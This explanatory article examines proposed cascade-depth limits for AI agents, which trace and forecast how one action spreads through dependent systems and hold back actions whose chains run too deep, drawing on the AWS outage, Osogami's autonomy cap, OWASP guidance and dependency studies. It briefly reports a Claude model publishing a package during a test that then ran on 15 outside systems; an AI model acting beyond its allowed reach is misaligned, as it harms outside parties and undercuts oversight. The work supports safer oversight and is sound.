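# Cascade-depth limits on autonomous AI actions: simulating and bounding downstream effects

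## How one action spreads through connected systems, and why a depth limit is proposed

A cascade-depth limit is a safety rule for AI agents that act on connected computer systems. Before an agent acts, software forecasts the chain of effects the action would set off in other systems. If that chain exceeds a fixed number of steps, the rule blocks the action, defers it or passes the decision to a person. No established paper or standard proposes the rule under this name. It combines parts that engineers and researchers have mostly developed for other purposes. These include maps of which system relies on which, failure prediction, trial runs on a copy, and caps on how much an agent may do without supervision.

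An "agent" here is a large language model inside software that runs a loop, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with the tools it has, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next plan. The tools may edit files, run database commands or call another company's service. The software may also include checkpoints where an action waits for approval, and a depth limit would fit at such a checkpoint.

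### The renamed column

Suppose a retail company asks a coding agent to tidy its database, and the agent renames a column in the orders table from `qty` to `quantity`. The new name is the direct effect of the action, and any change that follows in another system is an indirect effect.

Two programs read the column. A billing service uses it to calculate what each customer owes and passes the amounts to an invoicing system. A nightly reporting job adds up the units sold and passes the totals to a second AI agent, which restocks the warehouse by ordering from an outside supplier. Each link is a dependency, meaning that one system cannot work, or cannot work correctly, without the other.

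After the rename, the billing service requests `qty`, receives an error and stops, so no invoices go out. The reporting job raises no error because it treats a missing value as zero. The morning report therefore shows no sales, and the restocking agent cancels the next order. The agent has no information about the rename, and the cancellation looks reasonable given the report.

A cascade is a chain of this kind, in which one effect of an action causes further effects in other systems. Its depth is the number of causal steps from the system the agent changed to the furthest system affected. The database is at depth 0, billing and reporting at depth 1, invoicing and the restocking agent at depth 2, and the supplier at depth 3, so the cascade has depth 3. A system's fan-out is the number of further systems it directly affects. The database has a fan-out of two, and the billing service, the reporting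 job and the restocking agent each have a fan-out of one.

Blast radius, unlike depth, is the most harm that an action or an agent could do within its permissions and containment. If the coding agent's credentials also allow it to delete the orders table, the loss of that table falls within the agent's blast radius, even though the rename deletes nothing. The company can shrink the blast radius by removing the delete permission, but the rename would still have a depth of 3.

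### Seven systems in a row: the AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing capacity, and many of its services depend on one another. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in its Northern Virginia region spread through a large part of them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes in unusual detail how and when the fault spread. The outage began in conventional automation, not an AI agent. This automation maintains the DNS records (the entries that translate a service's name into network addresses) for DynamoDB, a database service that other AWS services rely on.

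The trigger was a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes run in a particular order. One program, the Planner, writes plans that list the addresses DynamoDB should use. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. That night one Enactor ran very late. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and then started deleting old ones. Meanwhile, the late Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its outdated one, and the clean-up deleted that outdated plan while it was in use. This left DynamoDB's regional address record empty, and the automation could not repair it.

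| Depth | System | Effect | Time (PDT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | DNS record for DynamoDB | Loses all its addresses | 11:48 PM |
| 1 | DynamoDB | Other programs cannot open new connections | 11:48 PM to 2:40 AM |
| 2 | The manager of the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's virtual machines | Status checks fail, leases on servers lapse, new virtual machines do not start | 11:48 PM to 5:28 AM |
| 3 | Network Manager, which configures new machines' connections | A backlog builds up, and new machines start without working connections | 5:28 to 10:36 AM |
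| 4 | Network Load Balancer, which spreads traffic over machines | Health checks fail on healthy machines and take capacity out of service | 5:30 AM to 2:09 PM |
| 5 | Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand | Terminated machines leave parts of it short of capacity | 7:04 to 11:27 AM |
| 6 | Connect, a call-centre service | Callers hear busy tones, error messages or silence | 7:04 AM to 1:20 PM |

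AWS does not number the steps, so the depths in the table are inferred from its description of what caused what. They also depend on how finely the systems are divided. The server manager and Network Manager both belong to EC2, so counting EC2 as one system would give five steps instead of six. A limit of "five steps" therefore has no fixed meaning until the people setting it define what counts as one system.

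Counting depth is also difficult because the same system can fail through more than one route. Connect first failed shortly before midnight, at depth 2, because of the DynamoDB fault, and most of its features recovered once DynamoDB did. At 7:04 AM it failed again, at depth 6, this time through the load balancers and Lambda. A program that recorded only the shortest route to each system would have missed the later failure. The chain also formed a loop at the load balancers, where flickering health checks put extra load on the health-check system, which slowed down and triggered an automatic failover that removed still more capacity. A counter therefore also needs a rule for loops, since they have no last step.

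Repairing the first failure in a chain may not repair the later ones, which is a reason to check an action's effects in advance. AWS restored the DNS records by 2:25 AM, but the disruption lasted almost twelve more hours, until 2:20 PM. So many server leases had lapsed that the manager could not renew them before they timed out again, and AWS had no established procedure for that situation. Some clusters of Redshift, its data warehouse service, came back only at 4:05 AM on 21 October, because Redshift's own automation had tried to replace their machines when new machines would not start. In the renamed-column example, restoring the old name would get billing running again within minutes, but the cancelled order would stay cancelled until someone noticed it.

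A depth limit probably would not have prevented this outage. The automation routinely updates DNS records, and much of the region depends on the one for DynamoDB. A rule that counted every system an update could conceivably reach would have blocked the routine updates too, while one that counted only expected failures would have allowed the update that caused the outage, because nobody knew about the race condition. The late Enactor had run a safety check comparing its plan with the one in force, but only once, before it started, and the delay made the result stale. A depth forecast can go stale in the same way, for example if another team connects a new program to the `qty` column between the forecast and the rename.

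AWS promised to fix the race condition, to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during a failover, and to slow incoming work when a queue grows long. The last two remedies limit how much disruption one link can pass to the next, without counting links.

### The check, step by step

A depth limit would run as a sequence between the agent's decision and its execution. For the rename, with a limit of two steps, it would go roughly as follows:

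1. *Propose.* The agent submits the rename command without running it.
2. *Trace.* Software follows the recorded dependencies outward from the table of orders and lists every system it can reach: billing, reporting, invoicing, the restocking agent and the supplier.
3. *Predict.* For each system on the list, the software estimates whether the rename would break it or change its behaviour. A program that reads the table but never uses `qty` drops out here.
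4. *Compare.* The software counts the steps to the furthest system that it expects the rename to affect. The count is three, which exceeds the limit.
5. *Act, defer or ask.* Had the count been two or less, the rename would go ahead. As it stands, the rename waits until programmers have updated billing and reporting, or a person receives the request together with the predicted chain and decides.

An action *a* goes ahead when *d̂(a)* ≤ *L*, where *d̂(a)* is its predicted depth and *L* is the limit. The true depth may differ from the prediction. If the records omit the link between the report and the restocking agent, the predicted depth falls to two (through billing to invoicing) and the rename passes. If the records still contain programs that the company retired years ago, the rule may hold back harmless changes. Much of the value of a depth limit therefore depends on the accuracy of the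 trace and predict steps.

### Reasons to look past the first effect

People who approve an agent's work usually see little beyond the proposed change. In the example, that is one correct line of database code that doesn't refer to a supplier. Approving every later step would not necessarily help, because each step can look sensible on its own, as the cancelled order does. Adversa AI, a security vendor, warns that cascading failures can bypass step-by-step human checks when agents plan, persist and delegate autonomously.

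Cascades can also spread from one organisation to another. Reid and his co-authors sort deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. At one end, a single organisation controls every agent; in the middle, several organisations operate under agreed rules; at the other end, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. They argue that the less governance the agents share, the more of the useful controls lie outside the deploying organisation's reach. The rename starts inside one company and ends outside it. The company can correct its own report, but it cannot make the supplier give back a delivery slot that has gone to another customer. This is a reason to set a limit at the last step the company controls, wherever that step falls.

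In a 2026 incident, an agent's action crossed such a boundary. Anthropic disclosed in July that one of its Claude models had published a software package during a test and that the package had then run on 15 outside systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The place of publication is at depth 0 and the 15 systems are at depth 1, with a fan-out of 15. On those facts, the cascade was wide but shallow, and a limit of one or two steps would have allowed it. Tracing would also have been difficult, because no system could have had a recorded dependency on a package that did not yet exist.

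Speed is another reason for a depth limit. One of the failures Reid and colleagues examine is oversight that becomes saturated faster than people can intervene. The timings from AWS show how long intervention can take, even for specialists working on their own systems. The status checks at depth 2 began to fail in the first minute, but engineers needed 50 minutes to identify the DNS record as the source. Later that morning, monitoring flagged the load balancers at 6:52 AM, but engineers didn't switch off the automatic failover until 9:36 AM, when Lambda and Connect had been failing for two and a half hours. An agent that can issue further actions in the meantime leaves people even less chance to correct the effects afterward.

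Finally, forecasts tend to become less accurate with each step, because a prediction about the supplier depends on earlier predictions about the report and the restocking agent, including any errors in them. On this view, the limit marks the depth beyond which forecasts are too unreliable to use.

These are good reasons for looking beyond an action's direct effect, but weaker reasons for counting steps. The package incident had a depth of 1, and the most damaging failure in the rename example may well be the billing service's, also at depth 1. Depth is easy to state and to compare with a limit, but it measures how many steps an effect is from the action rather than how large the effect is. Researchers who work on impact measures would instead limit the size of an agent's side effects.

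### A cap on the length of action sequences

The published proposal closest to a depth limit is in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, a position paper from IBM Research in Tokyo. Osogami (2025) argues that regulators should limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. The paper is about human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, which are far more severe than broken invoices, but an argument with the same structure applies to smaller failures.

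The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Osogami objects that agents gain much of their ability from computation at the time of use, when they search and plan. That computation is hard to regulate directly because several copies of an agent may work in parallel, one run may reuse the stored results of another, and an agent that keeps learning blurs the line between training and use. Osogami therefore focuses instead on agents' actions, since these are how agents affect the world.

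Formally, an agent takes actions *a₀, a₁, …, a_{T−1}* while the world moves through states *s₀, s₁, …, s_T*. The probability of each new state, *p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})*, depends on the previous state and action. Conventional work on safe control judges an action by the state in which the agent takes it. Osogami's view is that, for global-scale risks, nobody can properly define the relevant state, let alone observe it. Osogami therefore proposes judging the sequence of actions alone and requiring it to be safe from any starting state that one would normally encounter.

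Osogami calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if it carries low existential risk and "strongly acceptable" if it carries very low risk. The simplest version of the rule raises the limit one action at a time. If experience has shown all sequences of *T* − 1 actions to be strongly acceptable, sequences of *T* actions count as acceptable, and the agent may take up to *T* actions before it has to consult a human. Only some actions need to count toward the limit, such as calls to outside services and dealings with people, while internal reasoning steps might not. Developers would submit to a regulator a description of the permitted actions, the proposed autonomy limit, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

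The weak point is the claim about "all" sequences. With 100 permitted actions, there are ten billion sequences of length five, so any real evidence would come from a small sample, and the sequences that a capable planner would choose may be rare in it. Osogami concedes that length is not a direct proxy for risk, and claims only that the space of dangerous sequences grows with length. The paper also leaves several questions open, including which actions should count, how to handle several interacting agents, and how to ensure that an agent really stops at its limit.

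The number of actions an agent takes does not determine their cascade depth. The rename is a single action with a depth of 3, while 500 edits in a private scratch copy that no other system reads have a depth of 0. Osogami's cap, which counts the agent's own actions, would stop the agent making the edits long before the one doing the rename. A depth limit would do the reverse because it counts what happens after an action.

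For several agents working together, Osogami extends the sequence to an "action graph", which joins all the agents' actions, and limits its size in the same way. This works if a central controller tracks the agents or if they report their actions to each other. The paper has no solution for agents that collaborate implicitly, by chance. The coding agent and the restocking agent are close to that case because they exchange no messages and only a nightly report connects them. A dependency map could in principle record that connection, which is an advantage of following effects over counting actions.

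Osogami's main argument also counts against depth limits. A depth limit requires knowledge of the environment, which the paper says one cannot have in open-ended settings. This objection is weaker inside a single company, where records of database queries and calls between services capture at least some of the dependencies. It is stronger at the supplier, whose systems the company cannot see, and strongest for the global risks that Osogami has in mind.

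### Cascading failures in the OWASP list

Security practitioners have approached the problem as one of containment. In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, developed with more than 100 experts, in which entry ASI08 covers cascading failures (OWASP, 2025). In *Agentic Security*, project co-lead Sotiropoulos (2026) summarises ASI08 as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across interlinked agents and does more harm through chained autonomous actions. *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson from the security company Snyk, explains that a fault confined to one compromised agent or input usually belongs under another heading, such as poisoned memory. ASI08 applies once the fault spreads to other agents, sessions or domains, however it arose.

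Sotiropoulos illustrates the entry with an example from automated cyber defence. A detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. Other defence agents trust the alert and run their prepared responses, which isolate networks and shut down services. The organisation suffers an outage even though no one attacked it. As in the rename example, each agent after the first responds sensibly to the input it receives.

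*Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*, by the developer Velida, lists ten OWASP guidelines for ASI08 and applies them to a small health-tracking application. Several cover isolation through sandboxes, minimal permissions, separate network segments, and short-lived credentials limited to the task at hand. Another separates planning from execution, so that an independent policy engine can stop a harmful action even when the agent's reasoning is wrong. The guidelines also include rate limits, with a pause when commands spread unusually fast. SecureFlag, a training vendor, adds quotas and circuit breakers, which cut the connection between planner and executor when automation gets out of control. In Velida's application, a circuit breaker opens when 10% of calls fail within 30 seconds, and further calls then fail immediately instead of adding load to a struggling service.

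None of the measures that Velida and SecureFlag describe counts causal steps. In one that SecureFlag describes, operators replay an agent's recent actions in an isolated environment and block any expansion of its policy unless the replay stays within safe blast-radius limits. This trial takes place before an agent receives more freedom, whereas a depth limit would require a check before each action.

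The guideline on human gates applies most directly to the renamed column. As Velida quotes it, it calls for checkpoints, governance agents or human review before high-risk outputs travel downstream. The company could place such a gate between the reporting job and the restocking agent. A reviewer who saw a report of zero sales on an ordinary trading day would probably hold it back, and the order would go out as usual, without anyone having forecast the effects of the rename. The gate would not help the billing service, which would have stopped by then.

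## Tracing dependencies outward from an action

To trace an action's effects, software needs the action, the resources it changes (in the rename, one column of the orders table) and a dependency graph, a map of systems and resources with an arrow wherever one relies on another. The software follows the recorded dependencies from the changed resources to find every system they lead to, a set called reachability, and gives each system a depth.

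Each arrow points from a component to one it relies on, so faults spread against the arrows and the search follows them backwards. For example, billing relies on the orders table, so the arrow runs from billing to the table, but a fault in the table spreads to billing. Likewise, when services call each other over a network, a broken service first affects its callers, because they rely on it. Engineers call the number of callers a service's fan-in. In a cascade that starts at the service, the same number is its fan-out.

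### Where the graph comes from

Few companies keep a complete dependency graph, but most keep records that software can use to assemble a partial one. A manifest file lists the packages a program needs. A database schema lists tables, columns and the links between them. Data lineage shows which job produced which data from which source, so it is the most likely place to find a link between a nightly report and the orders table.

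A call trace records which service called which while handling one request. *Complexity at Scale* (Winchester, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, numbers every call. If the service that received call 0.2 then calls another service, the new call is numbered 0.2.1, so the number shows how deep in the request the call is.

Dependency records go out of date quickly. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) reports that 180,000 new service names appeared at Meta in 22 months, and that Meta retired 89.7% of them at some point. A month-old dependency graph would include retired services and omit new ones.

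An AI agent's tools could come with declarations of what they read and change. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office and shop in which every tool has a declared effect: pure (it only computes), read, write or destructive. Each tool also has a "footprint" that names the resources it reads and writes. The footprint of `update_event` is the single calendar event given in its arguments, and the footprint of `find_events` is all events. If an argument is still unknown when the software analyses the call, it is replaced by a wildcard that stands for every resource of that kind.

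Kovalenko and Redchych use the declarations to train small models and check their behaviour, not to trace cascades. But a write footprint lists the changed resources a trace has to start from, and matching one tool's writes against other tools' reads would produce some of the arrows. The declarations for tools in ordinary use contain much less information. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only or destructive, but these marks are only advisory. In a census of 98,291 registered tools cited by Kovalenko and Redchych, the marks were widespread but too coarse to show what a call does.

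### The search

Given a graph, the usual method is a breadth-first search, which visits everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on. In the pseudocode below, `dependents[u]` is the list of systems that rely directly on `u`, and `L` is the depth limit.

```
trace(changed, dependents, L):
    depth = {r: 0 for each r in changed}
    queue = the resources in changed
    while queue is not empty:
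        u = remove the first item from queue
        if depth[u] > L: continue
        for each v in dependents[u]:
            if v has no depth yet:
                depth[v] = depth[u] + 1
                add v to the end of queue
    return depth
```

The search stops one step past the limit. If reachability is the only test, a single system at depth *L* + 1 is enough to hold the action back, and anything further out would not change the result. The search is quick even for a large company because it handles each system and each link at most once. The graph that Winchester and colleagues assembled for Alibaba has 64,751 microservices (small services that each do one job) and 543,948 links, and an ordinary computer can search it in seconds.

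The line "if v has no depth yet" stops the search from going round a loop forever. It also gives each system the depth of the shortest route to it, but a fault may take a longer one, as it did in the second failure of Amazon's Connect service. Longer routes are probably common, since the median service appeared at six different call depths in the advertising requests that Huye and colleagues examined at Meta. A more cautious rule would use the longest route. This is easy to find in a graph without loops, but nobody knows a fast general method for graphs that have them.

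### The rename on an incomplete graph

Suppose the retail company builds its graph from logs of calls between services during working hours. The reporting job runs at night and reads the database directly, so it doesn't appear in those logs. The graph then includes only the branch through billing.

| System | Depth in the recorded graph | True depth |
|---|---|---|
| Orders table | 0 | 0 |
| Billing service | 1 | 1 |
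| Invoicing system | 2 | 2 |
| Reporting job | missing | 1 |
| Restocking agent | missing | 2 |
| Supplier | missing | 3 |

With a limit of 2, the search starts at the orders table and finds one dependent, billing, at depth 1. From billing it reaches invoicing at depth 2. The records list nothing that relies on invoicing, so the queue empties and the greatest depth found is 2. The rename goes ahead, although a dependency missing from the records makes its true depth 3.

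One missing arrow, from the reporting job to the table, is enough to cause this. Even if the company had recorded that the restocking agent reads the report and that the supplier receives the agent's orders, the search would not use those links because it would never reach the report.

A stricter limit would help only by luck. With a limit of 1, the check would hold the rename because of invoicing, and the reviewer would see a chain ending in unsent invoices. They might fix billing, approve the change and still lose the warehouse order.

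### Two opposite errors

According to *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026), reachability marks some systems that would tolerate the change and misses failures that travel through dependencies absent from the graph. The paper calls these dependencies hidden channels, and it calls the components that a change actually breaks the change's blast set. If *R* is the reachable set and *B* the blast set, the false alarms are the systems in *R* but not in *B*, and the misses are those in *B* but not in *R*.

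False alarms can raise the predicted depth. If a third program reads customer names from the orders table and never uses `qty`, a graph that records dependencies by table will still list that program and everything that relies on it. The predicted depth can also be too low when dependencies run through hidden channels, as in the rename. If the graph were complete, *R* would contain all of *B* and the list could err only by including too much, but with hidden channels *R* may omit parts of *B*.

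Recording finer detail reduces the false alarms. The graph that Su and colleagues use has one layer for components and another for their interfaces, such as individual schemas and endpoints (the addresses at which a service accepts requests), and it labels each link by kind. A search can then start from the changed column instead of the whole table. This detail does little to help with hidden channels, however. A company with the nightly job and one without it could have the same recorded graph. Su and colleagues point out that systems with identical extracted graphs can respond differently to the same change, so any forecast based only on the graph and the change has a minimum error.

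Some hidden channels run through shared hardware rather than calls or data links. Alibaba runs an average of 15 microservice instances per machine, and Winchester and colleagues note that competition for the same processor and memory can spread a fault between instances that never call each other. Call traces cannot show this. Other dependencies run through people and markets, which no software log records.

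Rarely used links also cause gaps. Winchester and colleagues studied front-end functions with one strongly dominant pattern of calls and found that about 15% of the rarer patterns shared no calls with the same function's dominant one. A graph built from a short sample is likely to miss such links, while one built from weeks of traces gives a link used once the same weight as one used every second. The microservice with the 26th-highest number of callers over the whole fortnight ranked 4,809th by its average number of callers in a single minute.

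### Change-impact analysis

The method, which software engineers call change-impact analysis, is much older than AI agents. *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (2018) follows Bohner in defining it as working out the potential effects of a proposed software change on a system. Bohner distinguishes the parts that an analysis predicts a change will affect (the candidate impact set) from the parts that the change does affect (the actual impact set), with separate sets for the affected parts that the analysis missed and the unaffected parts that it wrongly included. Reachability corresponds closely to the candidate impact set, and the blast set to the actual impact set.

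According to *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025), Arnold and Bohner divided change impact analysis into dependency analysis and traceability analysis. Dependency analysis follows links within the software, while traceability analysis follows links between documents and code, such as from a written requirement to the function that fulfils it. Both were meant for a programmer, who could review the list of affected parts and remove the implausible ones. A depth limit reduces the list to one number and applies it automatically, so errors a programmer would have caught can determine the outcome.

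*Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (Seedat, 2026) tries to fill gaps in the graph by comparing text. It scores every part of a system by how closely its text resembles that of the changed part. It then blends this score, using an adjustable weight, with a second one that spreads outward along the dependencies and weakens with each step. In the rename, the text comparison might well turn up the reporting job, whose code contains the word `qty`. The restocking agent's code probably doesn't contain it, but the second score could reach the agent through the report if the company had recorded that link. Seedat demonstrated the method on five labelled changes in one payment system, far too few to estimate how often it would work.

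### How deep real dependency chains are

The most detailed published depths for call traces come from Meta. Huye and colleagues analysed 6.5 million traces from one day in December 2022, covering ad management, the deferred work that starts when a user opens the notifications tab, and the ranking of items such as posts in a feed. They count the first service as depth 1, so the table subtracts one from their figures to show the number of steps between the first service and the deepest.

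| Workload | Median steps | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 1 | 5 | 18 |
| Notifications | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Ranking | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The traces are far wider than they are deep. At the widest level of the median notifications trace, services made 472 calls. However, a fault in a called service spreads back towards the first service, in the opposite direction to the calls.

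Google's figures fit that direction better. In *A Cloud-Scale Characterization of Remote Procedure Calls*, Seemakhupt, Stephens and colleagues (2023) examined more than 10,000 methods (procedures that one program can run on another machine) and counted each one's ancestors, which are the steps back to the start of the request. Half of the methods had fewer than 10 ancestors at the 99th percentile. The other half had 10 or more at that percentile, so longer chains do occur at Google, though they are uncommon.

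*A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports a maximum call depth above 15 in Alibaba traces from 2022. Among the 20 busiest services, some had a depth of 2 and others reached 6.

Real chains are probably somewhat deeper than these figures suggest, because some calls are missing from the logs. Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024), in *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba's Microservice Call-graph Datasets*, found that 35% of Alibaba's traces from 2021 and 11% of those from 2022 lacked at least one call in the middle of a chain. When they repaired the 2021 traces, the average maximum depth was 1.22 times that of traces rebuilt without regard to the errors. Meta's logging system cuts off deep branches more often than shallow ones. In the ranking traces, 80% of the call paths that reached the third level ended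 there at a service for which the log had no further information.

Fan-out varies much more than depth. At Alibaba, the median microservice has 2 callers and the most-called has 13,030. At Meta, the median service has 4 and the most-called has 14,084. Meta's most-called service is a vault that stores credentials for other services. A faulty change to it could affect all 14,084 callers at depth 1, so the cascade could be as shallow as the one from Anthropic's test package but far wider.

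Package registries, from which programmers download shared code, have longer chains. The largest is npm, for the JavaScript language. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) measured the dependency trees of top-level packages, on which no other package relies. In January 2017, more than half of npm's top-level packages had trees at least five levels deep. Across all seven registries, more than half had trees at least three levels deep. These figures are old, and the trees were still growing at the time. According to *Small World with High Risks* (2019), the average npm package relied directly on 1.3 others in 2011 and 2.8 in 2018. Including indirect dependencies, it relied on about 80 in 2018.

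The newer *A Large Scale Analysis of Semantic Versioning in NPM* (2023) instead counts how many packages rely on a given one. It ran npm's own dependency solver successfully on 696,419 packages. Half of them had two or fewer others relying on them, directly or indirectly, and 90% had 30 or fewer. A change to most packages can therefore affect very few others, while a change to a few can affect a large part of the registry. When left-pad's author withdrew the tiny package, more than 5,000 packages broke, and some of their maintainers had not known they relied on it.

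### Choosing the number

The measurements show little room between a limit that stops too much and one that stops almost nothing. In Meta's traces, a fault in the deepest service is usually one to three steps from the start of the request. A limit of 5 would rarely apply, because about 99% of traces are no deeper than that. A limit of 2 would hold back a change to the deepest service in at least half of the notifications traces, but in less than half of the advertising or ranking traces. Chains of five steps are common in npm, so a limit that works for a company's services may be useless for its packages.

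A trace covers one request, while a dependency graph merges millions of traces. The merged graph can join the beginning of one request to the end of another, creating routes that no request ever took, which makes predicted depths too high. Traces also make predicted depths too low, because a trace ends where the request began, but a cascade can continue past that point. If a wrong figure reaches a manager's screen or a restocking agent, no trace records the steps that follow.

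A company would be safer deriving the limit from its own graph. It could run the search from every table and service its agents can change, then look at the distribution of depths before choosing a limit. That would at least show how much routine work each possible limit would send to a person for approval, although hidden channels would distort these depths too.

### What counts as one system

As in the AWS outage, any such number also depends on where the people mapping the systems draw the boundaries between them. Winchester and colleagues found 64,751 microservices at Alibaba and 18,500 services at Meta, and suggest that Alibaba may divide its software more finely. Counts for the same company also differ. Du and colleagues report more than 17,000 microservices in Alibaba's 2022 traces.

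Meta's count of its services depends partly on how they are named. On an average day, about 60% of the service names belonged to a single platform that runs machine-learning models and gives each customer's model a separate name. The main web front end, which has 11,359 endpoints, counts as one service. Huye and colleagues say that "service" is too poorly defined for precise comparisons between companies.

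If the billing service were split into one program that reads orders and another that calculates amounts, invoicing would move from depth 2 to depth 3, and a limit of 2 would block a rename it had previously allowed. npm is an extreme case because its programmers publish very small packages, often a single function, and each can add a link to a chain. Merging systems into one node removes steps but adds dependencies that don't exist. If Meta's front end is treated as a single node, a fault that affects one endpoint appears to threaten everything that calls any of the other 11,358.

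One possible solution uses the graph of Su and colleagues, which records the component that owns each interface. A depth counter could follow individual columns and endpoints but add a step only when the path passes from one owner to another. Splitting billing into two programs under the same owner would then leave the depth unchanged. An agent or a team could still lower the count by registering several systems under one owner, so someone not bound by the limit would have to keep the register of owners.

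## Predicting which dependent systems will break

A search of the dependency graph lists every system that a change could reach, including some that would keep working, such as a program that reads only customer names when the change affects only other data. To exclude such systems from its count, the check needs a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action. The model can give each system a probability of breaking, such as 0.9 or 0.02.

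Years before language-model agents existed, roboticists built robots that simulated each action before taking it. Winfield, Blum and Liu gave small wheeled robots a "consequence engine" in *Towards an ethical robot* (2014). For each possible action, the engine simulated the robot, its surroundings and the other robots nearby, then scored the outcome. It blocked actions with bad outcomes and left the robot's ordinary controller to choose among the rest. According to Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), the engine simulated about 30 actions every half second, each over about 70 cm of movement.

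*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a test in which other robots stood in for people walking toward a hole, and the robot could drive into their path to make them turn away. It diverted a single "person" every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, partly because it did not always have time to reach both. In a later corridor experiment, which *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018) reports, the robot also simulated how the other robots would react to the walls and to each other. The researchers wrote all these models by hand, which is feasible for a corridor. A company with thousands of changing services would have to learn its forward model from examples.

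### Learning from changes that broke something

Su and colleagues trained a forward model of this kind and called it a Software World Model. It addresses a common problem with coding agents. An agent changes one repository (a project's store of code) and runs that repository's tests, which pass, and then a service in another repository fails. The model predicts the change's blast set. Formally, each component *v* has a state *x(v)*, either ok or broken. If *x′(v)* is its state after action *a* in situation *s*, the blast set is

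*B(s, a) = { v : x′(v) ≠ x(v) }*

The researchers collected training examples by making changes in test systems. They applied a change, ran the dependent systems' checks, recorded what broke, then restored the saved starting state and tried another change. The changes included the one an agent preferred, a plausible substitute, a risky one and a subtly wrong one. Because they all started from the same state, any difference in damage came from the changes. An ordinary log of an agent's work doesn't allow this comparison because it contains only one change from each state.

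Running changes takes substantial resources, so the researchers also compared ways of choosing which to run. One method favoured changes that trained models disagreed about, whose predicted effects differed from those implied by reachability, and that resembled few earlier examples. They scored predictions by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted failures that occur with the share of actual failures that the model predicts. With 100 examples, this method led to an F1 of 0.529, compared with 0.399 for random selection. With 360 examples, agents trained on data from the two methods performed about equally well.

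The researchers then fine-tuned a language model on the recorded outcomes. Its input describes the change, the known health of the components, and the part of the dependency graph within two links of the change. The model predicts which services will break, whether the repository's own tests would detect the failure, and what kind of dependency would carry it. During training, a program scored these predictions against the recorded outcomes.

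The training labels are only as accurate as the checks that produce them. After the rename, almost any test would catch the billing error, but the reporting job would be labeled "broken" only if a check compared its totals with the correct ones. The restocking agent would still be working as designed. A model trained on "ok" and "broken" labels could therefore miss the branch that gives the rename its depth of 3.

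### From probabilities to a decision

A language model can give different answers to the same question, and Su and colleagues use this variation to estimate how likely a change is to break each system. They sample many predictions for the change and define a system's break probability, *β*, as the share of predictions that list it. If 48 of 64 predictions list billing, its *β* is 0.75, whereas reachability could only give it 0 or 1.

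The agent can update a dependent system before the change lands, at a cost *c_act*, or risk leaving it broken, at a cost *c_dmg*. Updating in advance has the lower expected cost when

*β > c_act / c_dmg*

In the experiments, an update costs 0.05 and a broken system costs 0.25, so the threshold is 0.2. The agent can also check whether one system would break, at a cost of *c_chk*, and update it only if so. The expected cost is then *c_chk + β c_act*, and the check is worthwhile when this is lower than both *c_act* and *β c_dmg*. If *c_chk* is 0.02, this is true for *β* between 0.1 and 0.6.

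The table applies these costs to the rename, with invented probabilities.

| System | *β* | Cost of updating now | Expected cost of leaving it | Expected cost of checking first | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing service | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.065 | Update |
| Reporting job | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.035 | Check |
| Program that reads customer names | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.021 | Leave |

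With these values, all failures count as equally bad, but a company could set its own. If it valued a lost delivery at 5 instead of 0.25, the threshold for preventing that loss would fall from 0.2 to 0.01. Under the rule, the company would then act to prevent the loss even when its forecast probability was low.

Probabilities also help an agent choose between alternative changes. In 90 sets of alternatives, picking the change with the smallest predicted blast set left an average of 0.593 more services broken than the best available choice. Picking by reachability left an average of 1.430 more broken than the best choice, partly because changes that reach the same number of systems tie.

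However, the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that choosing actions by their predicted outcomes can favour those whose predictions are too optimistic. For example, an agent that drafted 20 versions of a change and submitted the one with the lowest predicted depth would tend to submit one whose depth the model had underestimated.

### How the predictions compared with the graph

Su and colleagues ran most of their tests on artificial systems of four to seven services. Their generator hid some dependencies from the recorded graph to imitate the gaps that real extraction tools leave. It hid 60% of the links where one service reads another's database columns, 35% of the calls between services, and none of the package dependencies listed in manifest files. The renamed column involves the kind of link it hid most often. In the test set, 34.8% of broken dependents were reachable only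 through hidden links.

On 90 changes from systems outside the training set, the model's F1 averaged 0.571 over three training runs, compared with 0.431 for reachability. Reachability was better at predicting failures that travelled along recorded links. The model still missed many failures that travelled through hidden channels, but it predicted them better than reachability did, with an F1 of 0.304 against 0.189. Across nine trained versions, 85% of the failures the model missed and 96% of its false alarms were in systems that reachability had not listed. The two methods therefore complement each other, and a depth check could use both.

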